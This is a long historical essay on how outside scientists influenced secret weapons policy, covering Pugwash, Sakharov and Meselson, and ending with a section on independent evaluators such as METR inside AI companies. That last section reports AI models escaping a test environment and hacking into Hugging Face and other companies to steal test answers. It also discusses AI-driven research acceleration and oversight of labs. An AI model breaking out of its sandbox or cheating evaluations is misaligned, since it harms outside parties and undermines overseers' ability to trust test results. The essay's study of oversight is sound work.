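Nuclear testing was on the agenda of the first Pugwash conference. By the end of 1962, the nuclear powers had set off explosions equivalent to more than 500 million tons of TNT. Linus Pauling and Andrei Sakharov had by then reached similar conclusions about the harm from testing. Pauling, an American chemist who had no part in the weapons program, campaigned in public and joined a demonstration outside the White House in 1962. Sakharov, who was designing Soviet hydrogen bombs, appealed to his superiors in private.

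Journalists worried most about strontium-90, especially after a survey of baby teeth in St. Louis. Strontium-90 has a half-life of about 30 years, so only a thousandth remains after 300 years. Pauling and Sakharov were more concerned about carbon-14, which has a half-life of some 5,600 years, so about 96 percent remains after 300 years. Each person receives a tiny dose, but people keep receiving it for thousands of years. Adding up the harm over that period, both men estimated millions of cancers and genetic defects. Both estimates assumed that harm is proportional to dose, even at very low doses, which some other scientists disputed.

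Sakharov had little success in persuading the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, even though he knew the secrets, his government needed his skills, and he could put his case to Khrushchev himself. Slides published by ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, quote Khrushchev's answer that he would be "a jellyfish" and not the head of the government if he listened to people like Sakharov. Von Hippel writes that Sakharov became a dissident after Khrushchev ignored his pleas for fewer large tests.

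Pugwash scientists worked on a different obstacle, the difficulty of identifying underground tests. Other countries could detect a test in the atmosphere from its debris, but an underground test produces a tremor that may look like a small earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to inspect suspicious sites in the Soviet Union at least eight times a year. Soviet leaders deeply distrusted this demand, and Rotblat remembered them offering two inspections. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested using "black boxes", sealed sets of instruments that would record tremors without a foreign inspector present.

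British Pugwash says that this meeting influenced the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and Rubinson's review also cites people close to the negotiations who credited Pugwash. But the treaty banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The black boxes were needed only for underground tests, which it did not ban. The scientists had offered a technical answer to a dispute that was partly political. Rotblat recalled a secret meeting on the number of inspections at which the participants realized that the US Senate would reject a complete ban even if the Soviets accepted one.

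The talks may have helped to keep negotiations going, but the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and public anger over fallout probably mattered more. Spencer writes that governments arranged the test ban treaty hastily after the crisis, and that the protest marches were a major impetus. The treaty came six years after the first Pugwash conference and nine years after the *Lucky Dragon* accident. Von Hippel calls it an environmental treaty because it ended most of the fallout while the arms race continued with underground tests.

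### The case against missile defense

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tries to shoot down incoming missiles. By 1964, American scientists at Pugwash were arguing that such systems would make both countries less safe by speeding up the arms race, since the cheapest way to counter a rival's interceptors was to build more warheads. The Soviet Union began deploying interceptors around Moscow in 1962 and 1963 and eventually built 64. According to von Hippel, the United States responded with missiles that carried several warheads each, which added thousands of warheads to its arsenal.

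The Americans also thought that defenses would make war more likely in a crisis. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each and can each shoot down 200. If one strikes first and destroys all but 250 of the other's warheads, it can shoot down 200 of those when the other retaliates, and only 50 get through. Without defenses, it would face all 250. Defenses therefore give each side a stronger reason to strike first, and each knows that the other has the same incentive.

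This reasoning was unfamiliar to most Soviet participants. It assumed that each country should be able to destroy the other in retaliation, and that this ability kept the peace. Soviet military planners were still preparing to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent.

### How Millionshchikov changed his mind

In January 1964, at a conference in Udaipur, India, Millionshchikov argued that the Soviet Union should have missile defenses. He was a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences and close to the government. Rotblat remembered that the Soviets saw defending their people as almost a simple moral issue. The American scientist Jack Ruina argued against missile defenses, and Rotblat added that an attacker could always overwhelm them with cheaper missiles or decoys. The Western scientists did not think they had convinced Millionshchikov.

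He changed his mind within the year. According to British Pugwash, he later recorded that he had privately turned against missile defenses during a Pugwash meeting in 1964. Two Americans who knew him thought that informal meetings between the conferences had persuaded him.

Rotblat recalled that when the group met in Venice the following year, Millionshchikov arrived with detailed questions from his government and its generals about how missile defenses would affect the arms race. Rotblat concluded that Millionshchikov was collecting answers to use at home: "In Russia he took our position. In our meeting, he took their position!" If Rotblat was right, the Americans were supplying arguments to an ally inside the Soviet system who could not yet openly agree with them.

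The discussion continued in a smaller Soviet-American group, chaired by Millionshchikov and Paul Doty, an American biochemist, which met after Pugwash conferences between 1961 and 1975. Lev Artsimovich, the head of Soviet fusion research, also helped persuade his government, according to Physics Today's *Arms control physics*. Jeremy Stone, a leading member of the Federation of American Scientists, went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for a treaty (Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*). At a conference in 1967, a senior Soviet scientist spoke for limits on missile defenses and a Soviet military official spoke against them, and the political leaders learned of the disagreement. That December, Soviet officials attended one of the smaller group's meetings.

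Millionshchikov first opposed missile defenses in public at the 1969 conference in Sochi, five years after he had privately changed his mind. A month later the American and Soviet governments opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in Helsinki. In 1972, eight years after the American scientists made their case in Udaipur, the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country two defended sites, later reduced to one.

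The US government also had to change course, under public pressure. President Johnson approved a national missile defense in 1967, and the army planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of large cities. Residents objected, and Congress began to listen to scientists who had been saying that an enemy could easily defeat the system. Von Hippel thinks this forced President Nixon to trade away the American system for limits on the Soviet one.

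### Did the scientists change Soviet policy?

Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, makes the fullest case that these talks had influence. He used the Moscow archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry. His argument is a series of linked claims, and the evidence is stronger for the earlier claims than for the later ones.

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
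|---|---|---|
| The talks produced a new policy idea | Americans had worked out the case against missile defenses before they took it to Pugwash | None |
| The talks changed Soviet scientists' minds | Millionshchikov's own record, and the memories of Americans who met him before and after | Strong for him, thinner for the others |
| They would not have changed their minds otherwise | Other contacts were rare, but some Soviet citizens reached the same view by themselves or by reading American debates | Moderate |
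| The scientists passed the argument to Soviet leaders | They had the access, and the government later used the same argument, but almost no record of their advice survives | Moderate |
| The argument decided Soviet policy | Leaders also had other reasons to want the treaty | Uncertain |

The final claim depends on what Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and his colleagues believed about missile defense. They wanted some arms agreement with the United States, and several Soviet ABM projects had failed. If they had decided that the technology would not work, they would have given up almost nothing by signing the treaty and would probably have done so without hearing from Millionshchikov. They could have used the scientists' language just because the Americans liked it, and American officials would have explained the argument to them during the negotiations anyway. But if some of their advisers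 still expected a working defense, the treaty meant giving up something valuable, and the scientists' warnings could have persuaded them to sign.

The surviving evidence fits both accounts about equally well, so von Hippel is too confident when he says that the Soviet scientists convinced their leadership. There is perhaps an even chance that the Soviet Union would not have taken its position without Pugwash, which would still be a remarkable result for an organization that could barely pay its bills.

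The evidence that trust between the scientists mattered is mixed. They clearly came to trust one another, and Millionshchikov might not have believed the Americans otherwise. But there is no sign that the governments used Pugwash to exchange information about their missile defenses, or that friendships between physicists made officials more confident that the other side would keep its promises.

Historians study this case largely because it seems to have gone well, so it is better evidence of what unofficial talks can achieve at best than of what they usually achieve. The treaty's direct effects were also modest. Neither country was close to building an effective national defense, and the Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972. The agreement on offensive missiles signed alongside the treaty may have mattered more, and Pugwash probably had little to do with it. The main benefit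 was that these agreements, the first on arms control between the two countries alone, made later ones easier to negotiate.

### Who wrote the record

Much of the evidence comes from people with an interest in Pugwash's reputation. In his 1972 report, Millionshchikov listed six treaties he credited to Pugwash proposals, including the test ban, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ban on biological weapons. But Evangelista and colleagues note that he was trying to persuade the Soviet government to keep supporting the group. Spencer, a longtime Pugwash member, knows of no independent proof for most of the list, though she considers the evidence on the ABM Treaty abundant.

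Rotblat wrote several of the standard histories of Pugwash, but his memory was not always accurate. Thirty years later he placed the Udaipur meeting in 1965, a year too late, and his account of Millionshchikov's questions in Venice depends on the same memory. Outsiders have found such stories hard to check because, as Rubinson (2019) notes in *Pugwash literature review*, the meetings were private, the organization was complicated and there was no central archive. His review makes a good case that Pugwash influenced the test ban and the ABM Treaty, but it mostly collects what historians and participants had already said. In its newsletter, Pugwash (1976) claimed a part in both treaties but admitted to "only little progress" in reducing the danger of nuclear war.

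### Wilson's criticism of "stability"

American scientists told their Soviet colleagues that missile defenses threatened "stability". The historian Benjamin Wilson, who argues that elite advisers protected existing structures, questions that idea in his new book, *Strange Stability*. In a review with the same title, Matias (2026) reports Wilson's view that experts could make "stability" mean whatever they needed at the time. Wilson also describes a "doctrine of development without deployment", which let scientists oppose fielding a weapon while research on it continued to bring in money.

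Wilson's most striking example is a famous criticism of missile defense that Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin published in *Scientific American* in 1968. He says that their first draft supported the system, that the magazine's editors steered them towards opposing it, and that both men had contracts with weapons makers at the time.

In the 1960s the American and Soviet delegates to Pugwash assumed their countries would keep nuclear weapons to deter each other, but Japanese scientists objected and wanted to abolish the weapons. The ABM Treaty suited the American and Soviet delegates because it restricted missile defenses, which neither country could make work well, and left each country with enough warheads to destroy the other.

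Wilson's evidence is a good reason to ask who was paying the advisers, but it does not show that they were wrong about missile defense. The United States responded to Moscow's 64 interceptors with the kind of buildup the advisers had warned about. Wilson's criticism is stronger against the claim that Pugwash represented science against the arms race, because its American members were bringing Soviet colleagues a view of missile defense that was already respectable in Washington.

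### The Gorbachev years

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defense intended to make nuclear missiles obsolete. Critics called it Star Wars. The Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov formed a committee of scientists, which wrote to ask whether American scientists had changed their minds about missile defense. Stone replied that the Federation of American Scientists had not, and the committee invited Federation members to Moscow. Velikhov became an adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985. *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa 2021) describes von Hippel's work with Velikhov's group.

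Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, but American officials still doubted that anyone could verify a ban. In May 1986 Velikhov invited the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to monitor the halt. American seismologists set up instruments about 200 kilometers from the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, an arrangement similar to the black boxes Pugwash scientists had proposed 24 years earlier. Representative Edward Markey showed the first recording to the House of Representatives, which voted that summer for the United States to stop testing too. The Senate ended American tests in 1992, and a treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996.

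According to Rubinson's review, Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons. This is Gorbachev's own testimony, but it was also a gracious thing to say to Rotblat. Many observers think the activists had a negligible effect and give Reagan all the credit for ending the Cold War. The evidence about particular ideas is also uneven. Pugwash members promoted "non-offensive defense", forces that could protect a country but not invade another. While interviewing Rotblat, Spencer said no Soviet source had told her the idea came from the West, but by 2007 she was writing that Georgi Arbatov, an adviser to Gorbachev, had learned it from a group of Pugwash members.

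Sakharov had the quickest apparent success. Gorbachev had been refusing large cuts in nuclear weapons unless Reagan kept Star Wars within the limits of the ABM Treaty. In Moscow in April 1985, Stone had told Soviet scientists that the cuts should come first, because Congress would stop supporting Star Wars once both sides were disarming. Gorbachev released Sakharov from internal exile in December 1986. Two months later, at a forum in Moscow, Sakharov argued publicly that Star Wars would never have much military value and that Gorbachev should make the cuts without waiting. The Soviet leadership adopted that view two weeks later, according to Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*, whose author helped organize the forum. In December 1987 the two countries signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles.

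The timing suggests that Sakharov influenced Gorbachev, but Gorbachev had been hearing a similar argument for nearly two years and badly wanted to reduce the cost of the arms race. Sakharov had far less official standing in 1987 than when he was designing Khrushchev's bombs, but he was now advising a leader who was probably already looking for a reason to agree.

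## 1963–1992: Matthew Meselson and the end of the US biological weapons program

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which use living germs to spread disease. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been arguing against them for six years. The decision looks like the most complete success any outsider has had with a secret weapons program. But like Sakharov in 1987, Meselson was advising a leader who had other reasons to agree.

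### What Meselson saw at Fort Detrick

In the summer of 1963 the government's new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired Meselson as a consultant on the recommendation of Paul Doty, the biochemist who led the American side in the talks with Millionshchikov. The agency assigned him nuclear weapons in Europe, about which he knew nothing, so he asked to study chemical and biological weapons instead. He had a Top Secret clearance. He recalled in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, that he asked the CIA what other countries were doing and learned that it had suspicions but little hard knowledge.

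He then toured Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons laboratory in Maryland. His guide, a colonel, showed him a seven-story building with false windows and told him that the army made anthrax spores there in a 10,000-gallon reactor. When Meselson asked why, the colonel said that they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

Meselson thought the best reason to end the program was that biological weapons were cheap. The United States benefited from the high cost of nuclear weapons because it could afford them and few other countries could. If the army showed that germs could kill as many people for a fraction of the price, poorer countries would copy it. This argument holds whether or not the weapons are reliable, since unreliable ones would give the United States nothing and reliable ones would help weaker states more than they helped the United States.

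The weak point of this argument is its assumption that American restraint would hold other countries back, since a government that wanted germ weapons could develop them by itself. In *What Policy for Toxins?*, a paper on a related class of weapons, Meselson (1970) answered that the United States could at least avoid pioneering the technology and strengthen the legal and psychological barriers against it.

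The Fort Detrick story is a recollection from six decades later, but Meselson was making the same argument in the 1960s. According to *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, he told senators in April 1969 that biological weapons had advantages for "poor countries, small countries" without nuclear weapons. He called them "useless and foolish" between nuclear powers, because victims would take days to fall ill and the country under attack could still fire all its missiles.

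### The petition of 1967

Meselson wrote papers within the agency, and its director asked McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, to take up the question. By Meselson's account, Bundy told the agency to do so. A later memorandum by Fisher, the agency's deputy director, supports this account. *Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* states that the agency had been studying these weapons since November 1963 at the national security adviser's request. But Meselson thought West Germany had drawn more attention to the subject by asking for control over American chemical weapons on its soil, a request that went straight to the cabinet.

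In February 1967 Meselson, Doty and two colleagues delivered a petition to the White House. More than 5,000 scientists had signed it, including 17 Nobel laureates, according to The Harvard Crimson. The signers asked President Johnson to order a study of government policy, to stop using chemicals against people and crops in Vietnam, and to promise that the United States would never be the first to use chemical or biological weapons.

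*U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the memoranda that followed. Donald Hornig, Johnson's science adviser, had already recommended promising not to use biological weapons first. The President's Science Advisory Committee had told him it could think of no situation in which the weapons would have much military value. Hornig knew the petition was coming and used it to argue that a quiet statement beforehand would cause "the least fuss and controversy".

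Johnson asked his staff to look into a statement, and they drafted one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that it would remove options the president should keep. Robert McNamara had told Hornig that a clearer policy would help, but in May 1967 he advised against saying anything for now, and Johnson made no statement. Szilard's 1945 petition had failed without Truman seeing it, but the 1967 petition failed even though it reached the president's staff and the press on the same day.

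### The 1969 review

Melvin Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, started the review that ended the program. On April 30, 1969, he asked Henry Kissinger, now the national security adviser, for an immediate study because he expected criticism of the chemical and biological programs to grow. Nerve gas had killed about 6,000 sheep near an army test site in Utah the year before, and American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Meselson gave his Senate testimony in a closed session that same day, so it can hardly have prompted Laird's request.

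Kissinger ordered the study on May 28. The Pentagon was late with its contribution, and the final report did not reach the National Security Council until November 10.

Meselson had turned down a job in the new administration, but he knew Kissinger from Harvard. He recalled running into him at Boston's airport around the time Nixon took office. Kissinger asked, "What should I do about your thing?" and Meselson offered to write him some papers. He also gave Kissinger *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space, and remembered hearing that it had impressed Nixon. The Meselson CBW Archive's *1969*, a list of his letters from that year, includes Kissinger's note of thanks for the book. It also lists his letters to senators, congressional aides and Michael Guhin, the member of Kissinger's staff who worked on the review.

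Meselson may have remembered his friendship with Kissinger as closer than it was. In the interview, he said they were good friends who used to complain to each other about Harvard. But when the *New York Times* described him as Kissinger's close friend and neighbor, Meselson (1969) wrote to Kissinger that he would be glad if it were true but did not even know where Kissinger had lived in Cambridge. He may have written this to spare Kissinger embarrassment.

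Other scientists reached the White House through official channels. Lee DuBridge, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, was now Nixon's science adviser. On October 22 he told Kissinger that the President's Science Advisory Committee wanted the United States to renounce offensive biological warfare and destroy its stocks, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001).

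By then few officials needed persuading. The National Security Council staff set out four options that month, from keeping every kind of biological weapon to doing only defensive research. Laird's office recommended defensive research, and every agency except the Joint Chiefs agreed. The staff wrote that lethal germ weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". They were unreliable and hard to control, and would probably be redundant in a nuclear war. Retaliating with them would take too long, because the attack would first have to be detected and the enemy's population would then take time to fall ill.

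On November 17 Kissinger summarized both sides for Nixon. Those who wanted to keep the weapons argued that they might deter a germ attack, gave the president another option and would take a long time to rebuild. Their opponents answered that nuclear weapons already deterred such an attack and that nobody could be sure of controlling germs. Kissinger recommended limiting the program to defensive research.

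Neither paper used the argument that Meselson considered unanswerable. The staff noted that biological weapons were fairly cheap and that almost any industrial country could make them, but did not give this as a reason to renounce them. Kissinger may have found the argument convincing without writing it down, but the written case rested on how little the weapons would do for the United States.

At the council's meeting on November 18, Nixon called it "a difficult and unpleasant subject about which we have little real knowledge". General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, opened by defending chemical weapons. A week later Nixon renounced all biological warfare. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which contained the order, still allowed research on offensive uses that was necessary to design defenses. The United States kept its nerve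 gas for retaliation and promised not to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals first, but it exempted tear gas and herbicides from that promise.

### The decision on toxins

The order did not settle what to do about toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The army had 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin, which comes from a bacterium but cannot multiply or spread from one person to another. Officials could therefore classify toxins as chemical weapons, which Nixon had kept, or as biological weapons, which he had given up.

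Meselson sent Kissinger *What Policy for Toxins?* in January 1970. He argued that nerve gas was better than toxins for almost every military purpose. It acts quickly, and because it gets through the skin, enemy soldiers have to wear cumbersome suits, whereas a mask is enough protection against toxins. Better toxins might weigh less for the same effect, but the weight saved would matter little to the United States. A chemical war in Europe would require tens of tons of nerve gas munitions a day, while the country was already using thousands of tons of ordinary munitions a day in Vietnam. Lightness and low cost would help poorer countries far more than the United States.

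He ended with the president's credibility, quoting a *Washington Post* editorial that said Nixon could "scarcely have renounced typhoid only to embrace botulism".

Nixon could keep toxins, give up only those made from living organisms, or give them all up. DuBridge preferred the second option, which would have let the Pentagon develop toxins that chemists could make. In February 1970 Nixon chose the third. Meselson later heard that Kissinger had telephoned Doty from Florida that evening to look for the paper, and that only its section on credibility had mattered to the president.

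Part of this story can be checked against the paper, which does have a section on the president's authority and credibility. But Meselson also remembered the paper as saying nothing about toxins' lack of military value, and much of it is about that. Officials were also making the credibility argument. A memorandum to Nixon, *U.S. Policy on Toxins*, warned that keeping toxins would undermine the November announcement, and by Meselson's account the State Department also wanted to renounce them all. Even so, the toxin decision is the better evidence of his influence, because the government was divided and Nixon chose Meselson's position over his own science adviser's.

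### Meselson's share of the credit

Admirers gave Meselson much of the credit for the November decision. Representative Richard McCarthy (1969) wrote that Meselson deserved "a large measure" of it, and Martin Kaplan of the World Health Organization (1969) said he deserved "most". Both were allies writing within days of a victory, and neither had been present for the deliberations. Wampler points out that Nixon and Kissinger do not mention the decision in their memoirs.

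The failure of 1967 is more informative, because scientists asked for much less then and the Joint Chiefs' objections were still enough to stop them. In 1969 the Chiefs opposed a far larger step and lost. The main difference was that Laird wanted the change, while McNamara had not been willing to overrule the Chiefs. Public anger had also grown, and Nixon liked the idea of doing something Johnson had not managed. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger make that point to the White House staff.

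In 1969 Meselson wrote more letters about tear gas than about germ weapons, but he lost on tear gas. The day after Nixon's announcement, he asked Kissinger to interpret the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 treaty against chemical and biological warfare, as banning any chemical used to inflict casualties. Kissinger (1969) thanked him warmly, but the exemption for tear gas stayed. Meselson had the same contacts on both issues, but commanders were using tear gas in Vietnam every day and had never used germ weapons. The public was angriest about chemicals, but Nixon responded mainly by giving up germ weapons.

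Mauroni, a former army chemical officer, disputes that biological weapons were useless. He notes that the military was testing ways to spread germs over large areas, and thinks the science advisers exaggerated the dangers. But Meselson recalled that Fort Detrick had great trouble interesting any of the armed services in its weapons.

Nixon would probably have renounced germ weapons in 1969 even without Meselson's papers. The effect of Meselson's earlier work is harder to judge, because he had spent six years helping to turn a neglected subject into one that worried a Secretary of Defense. He had that much time because nobody was racing to finish the weapon.

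### The Soviet program

In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons. The convention has no inspectors. The CIA had already broken Nixon's order by keeping a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax. A Senate committee exposed the stock in 1975.

The Soviet violation was much larger. After signing, the Soviet government secretly expanded its program and hid much of it in institutes that appeared to do civilian research. Wampler suggests that revelations like that of the CIA's stock helped motivate the Soviet program. The expansion had begun before the Senate hearings, though the revelations may have confirmed Soviet suspicions.

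Meselson had told senators that germ weapons made no sense for a nuclear power, but the Soviet Union, also a nuclear power, then built the largest biological weapons program in history. He had also hoped that American restraint would keep advocates of these weapons abroad from justifying them by pointing to an American program. The United States did set an example, as it had not when Truman rejected the General Advisory Committee's 1949 advice on the hydrogen bomb, but Soviet leaders did not follow it. The American decision was still sensible if germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, because the United States then gave up little by acting alone.

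### Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory there, but the Soviet government blamed meat from infected animals. Meselson found the Soviet explanation plausible for years, because people do catch anthrax from meat and he could not visit the city to check. In 1988 he helped bring Soviet doctors to the United States to present it.

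In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, said that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson led a team to the city the following month. They interviewed victims' families and mapped where the victims had been during the day when the outbreak began. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory, and farm animals had died farther along the same line. Bad meat could not explain that pattern. Tissue that Russian pathologists had secretly kept showed that the victims had breathed in the spores. In 1994 Meselson and his colleagues published their conclusion that the anthrax had escaped from the laboratory.

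## 2023–2026: What outsiders can see and change at AI companies

A few companies hold most of the evidence that researchers need to judge the risks of AI. The companies keep their unreleased models, training methods and internal forecasts confidential, so outsiders usually see only what a company agrees to show them. Matthew Meselson had a similar difficulty with the Soviet account of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which he could not test until he was able to visit the city.

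METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, became a separate organization in December 2023. METR says it has since tried out risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It accepts no payment from these companies, but they give it access and free tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for.

At first, outside testers mostly examined one model at a time. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) still defined outside assessments as evaluations of models that confirm, or add to, the evidence for a company's safety claims. METR had argued in January 2025 that testing models before public release was not enough, because a model could be dangerous even earlier. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through a remote connection (METR, 2026). OpenAI let METR read the model's unedited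 written reasoning and use a version without the normal guardrails, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

### Employee-like access

Two disclosures in July 2026 made this dependence on the companies look riskier. OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that a contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access months before, and that its models had then broken into three other companies. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) argues that no independent institution would have discovered either incident if the companies had kept quiet. Hugging Face's security team had noticed the first break-in, but nobody had noticed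 the others when they happened.

On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer, and that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up. He proposed that every leading company take in embedded evaluators, people from an outside organization who would work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. They would report incidents, examine how the company trained its models and check whether it kept its safety commitments. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks, and said Anthropic would start without waiting for its rivals. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that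 the access would be permanent.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun work on these terms. Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can demand the removal of sensitive passages before publication. Its other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and less freedom to publish.

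OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements' terms are much better for outsiders than those METR accepted in June, as a comparison of the three arrangements shows.

| Arrangement | Who chose the evaluators | What they see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and METR, June 2026 | OpenAI | One model, its reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI approves the text |
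| Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | Anthropic | Much of what an employee sees | Anthropic can redact but not veto |
| OpenAI and four assessors, November 2026 | OpenAI | What each agreement covers | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Both companies entered these arrangements voluntarily and could withdraw. Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. That rule protects the evaluators' judgment, but the company still decides which evaluators to admit.

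### How METR measured the speed of Anthropic's research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, is the fullest example of what insider access can produce. METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from AI doing part of the research. Such gains could compound into an AI takeoff, which would leave outsiders very little time to respond.

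METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, finishing on October 29, with the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time evaluators. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the evaluators interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use. They also saw forecasts for a future model. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

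METR could publicly discuss only one measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single scale. METR compared how fast the company's scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they rose afterward.

| Estimate | New pace as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
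| Range under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

At 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in two. The lower estimate of 1.4 is a reason for caution. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Other companies may also tune their models more closely to the tests. The index covers only well-specified tasks whose answers a computer can check. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

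METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current increase. On a simple reading, that is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR did not think AI could yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it soon might. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

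### What a doubling implies

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by far more than a factor of two. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. Compute growth has not accelerated, so better methods must account for the whole increase. If compute and methods each used to contribute one unit of progress, doubling the total to four requires three units from methods, so methods would have to improve three times as fast. If methods had already supplied two-thirds of the progress, they would have to improve two and a half times as fast.

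Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, which gives a simple formula:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labor × compute for experiments)

With the same compute, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the nine to perhaps ten, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about twelve times as productive.

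The agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence than it seems. Cotra calls the calculation very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the square-root formula. METR itself had criticized Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey, partly because people are poor at judging how much AI helps them. But even a much smaller speed-up would greatly change how the company does research.

### What Anthropic redacted

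Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast methods were improving, and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. The company said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

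Readers can assess the claim that Anthropic is moving about twice as fast, because METR published its index estimates and their ranges. Little public evidence supports the claim that AI is responsible for most of the increase, because the redactions removed METR's reasons for it. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, because publishing the methods that work would help its rivals and intensify the race that Amodei wants to slow. But the same secrets are worth a great deal of money, and outsiders cannot tell which passages the company removed for safety and which for profit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the assessment at all. He suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.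 Redacting what METR publishes would not necessarily keep the evidence from lawmakers who demanded it.

METR's access revealed that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. In August the company said in its public risk report that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and concluded that the public report had, on the whole, understated the acceleration.

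This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress caused by AI as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, though Cotra thinks it already has.

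### Is METR a real check on Anthropic?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026), SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that it is not, citing personal ties, money, staff numbers and lack of authority.

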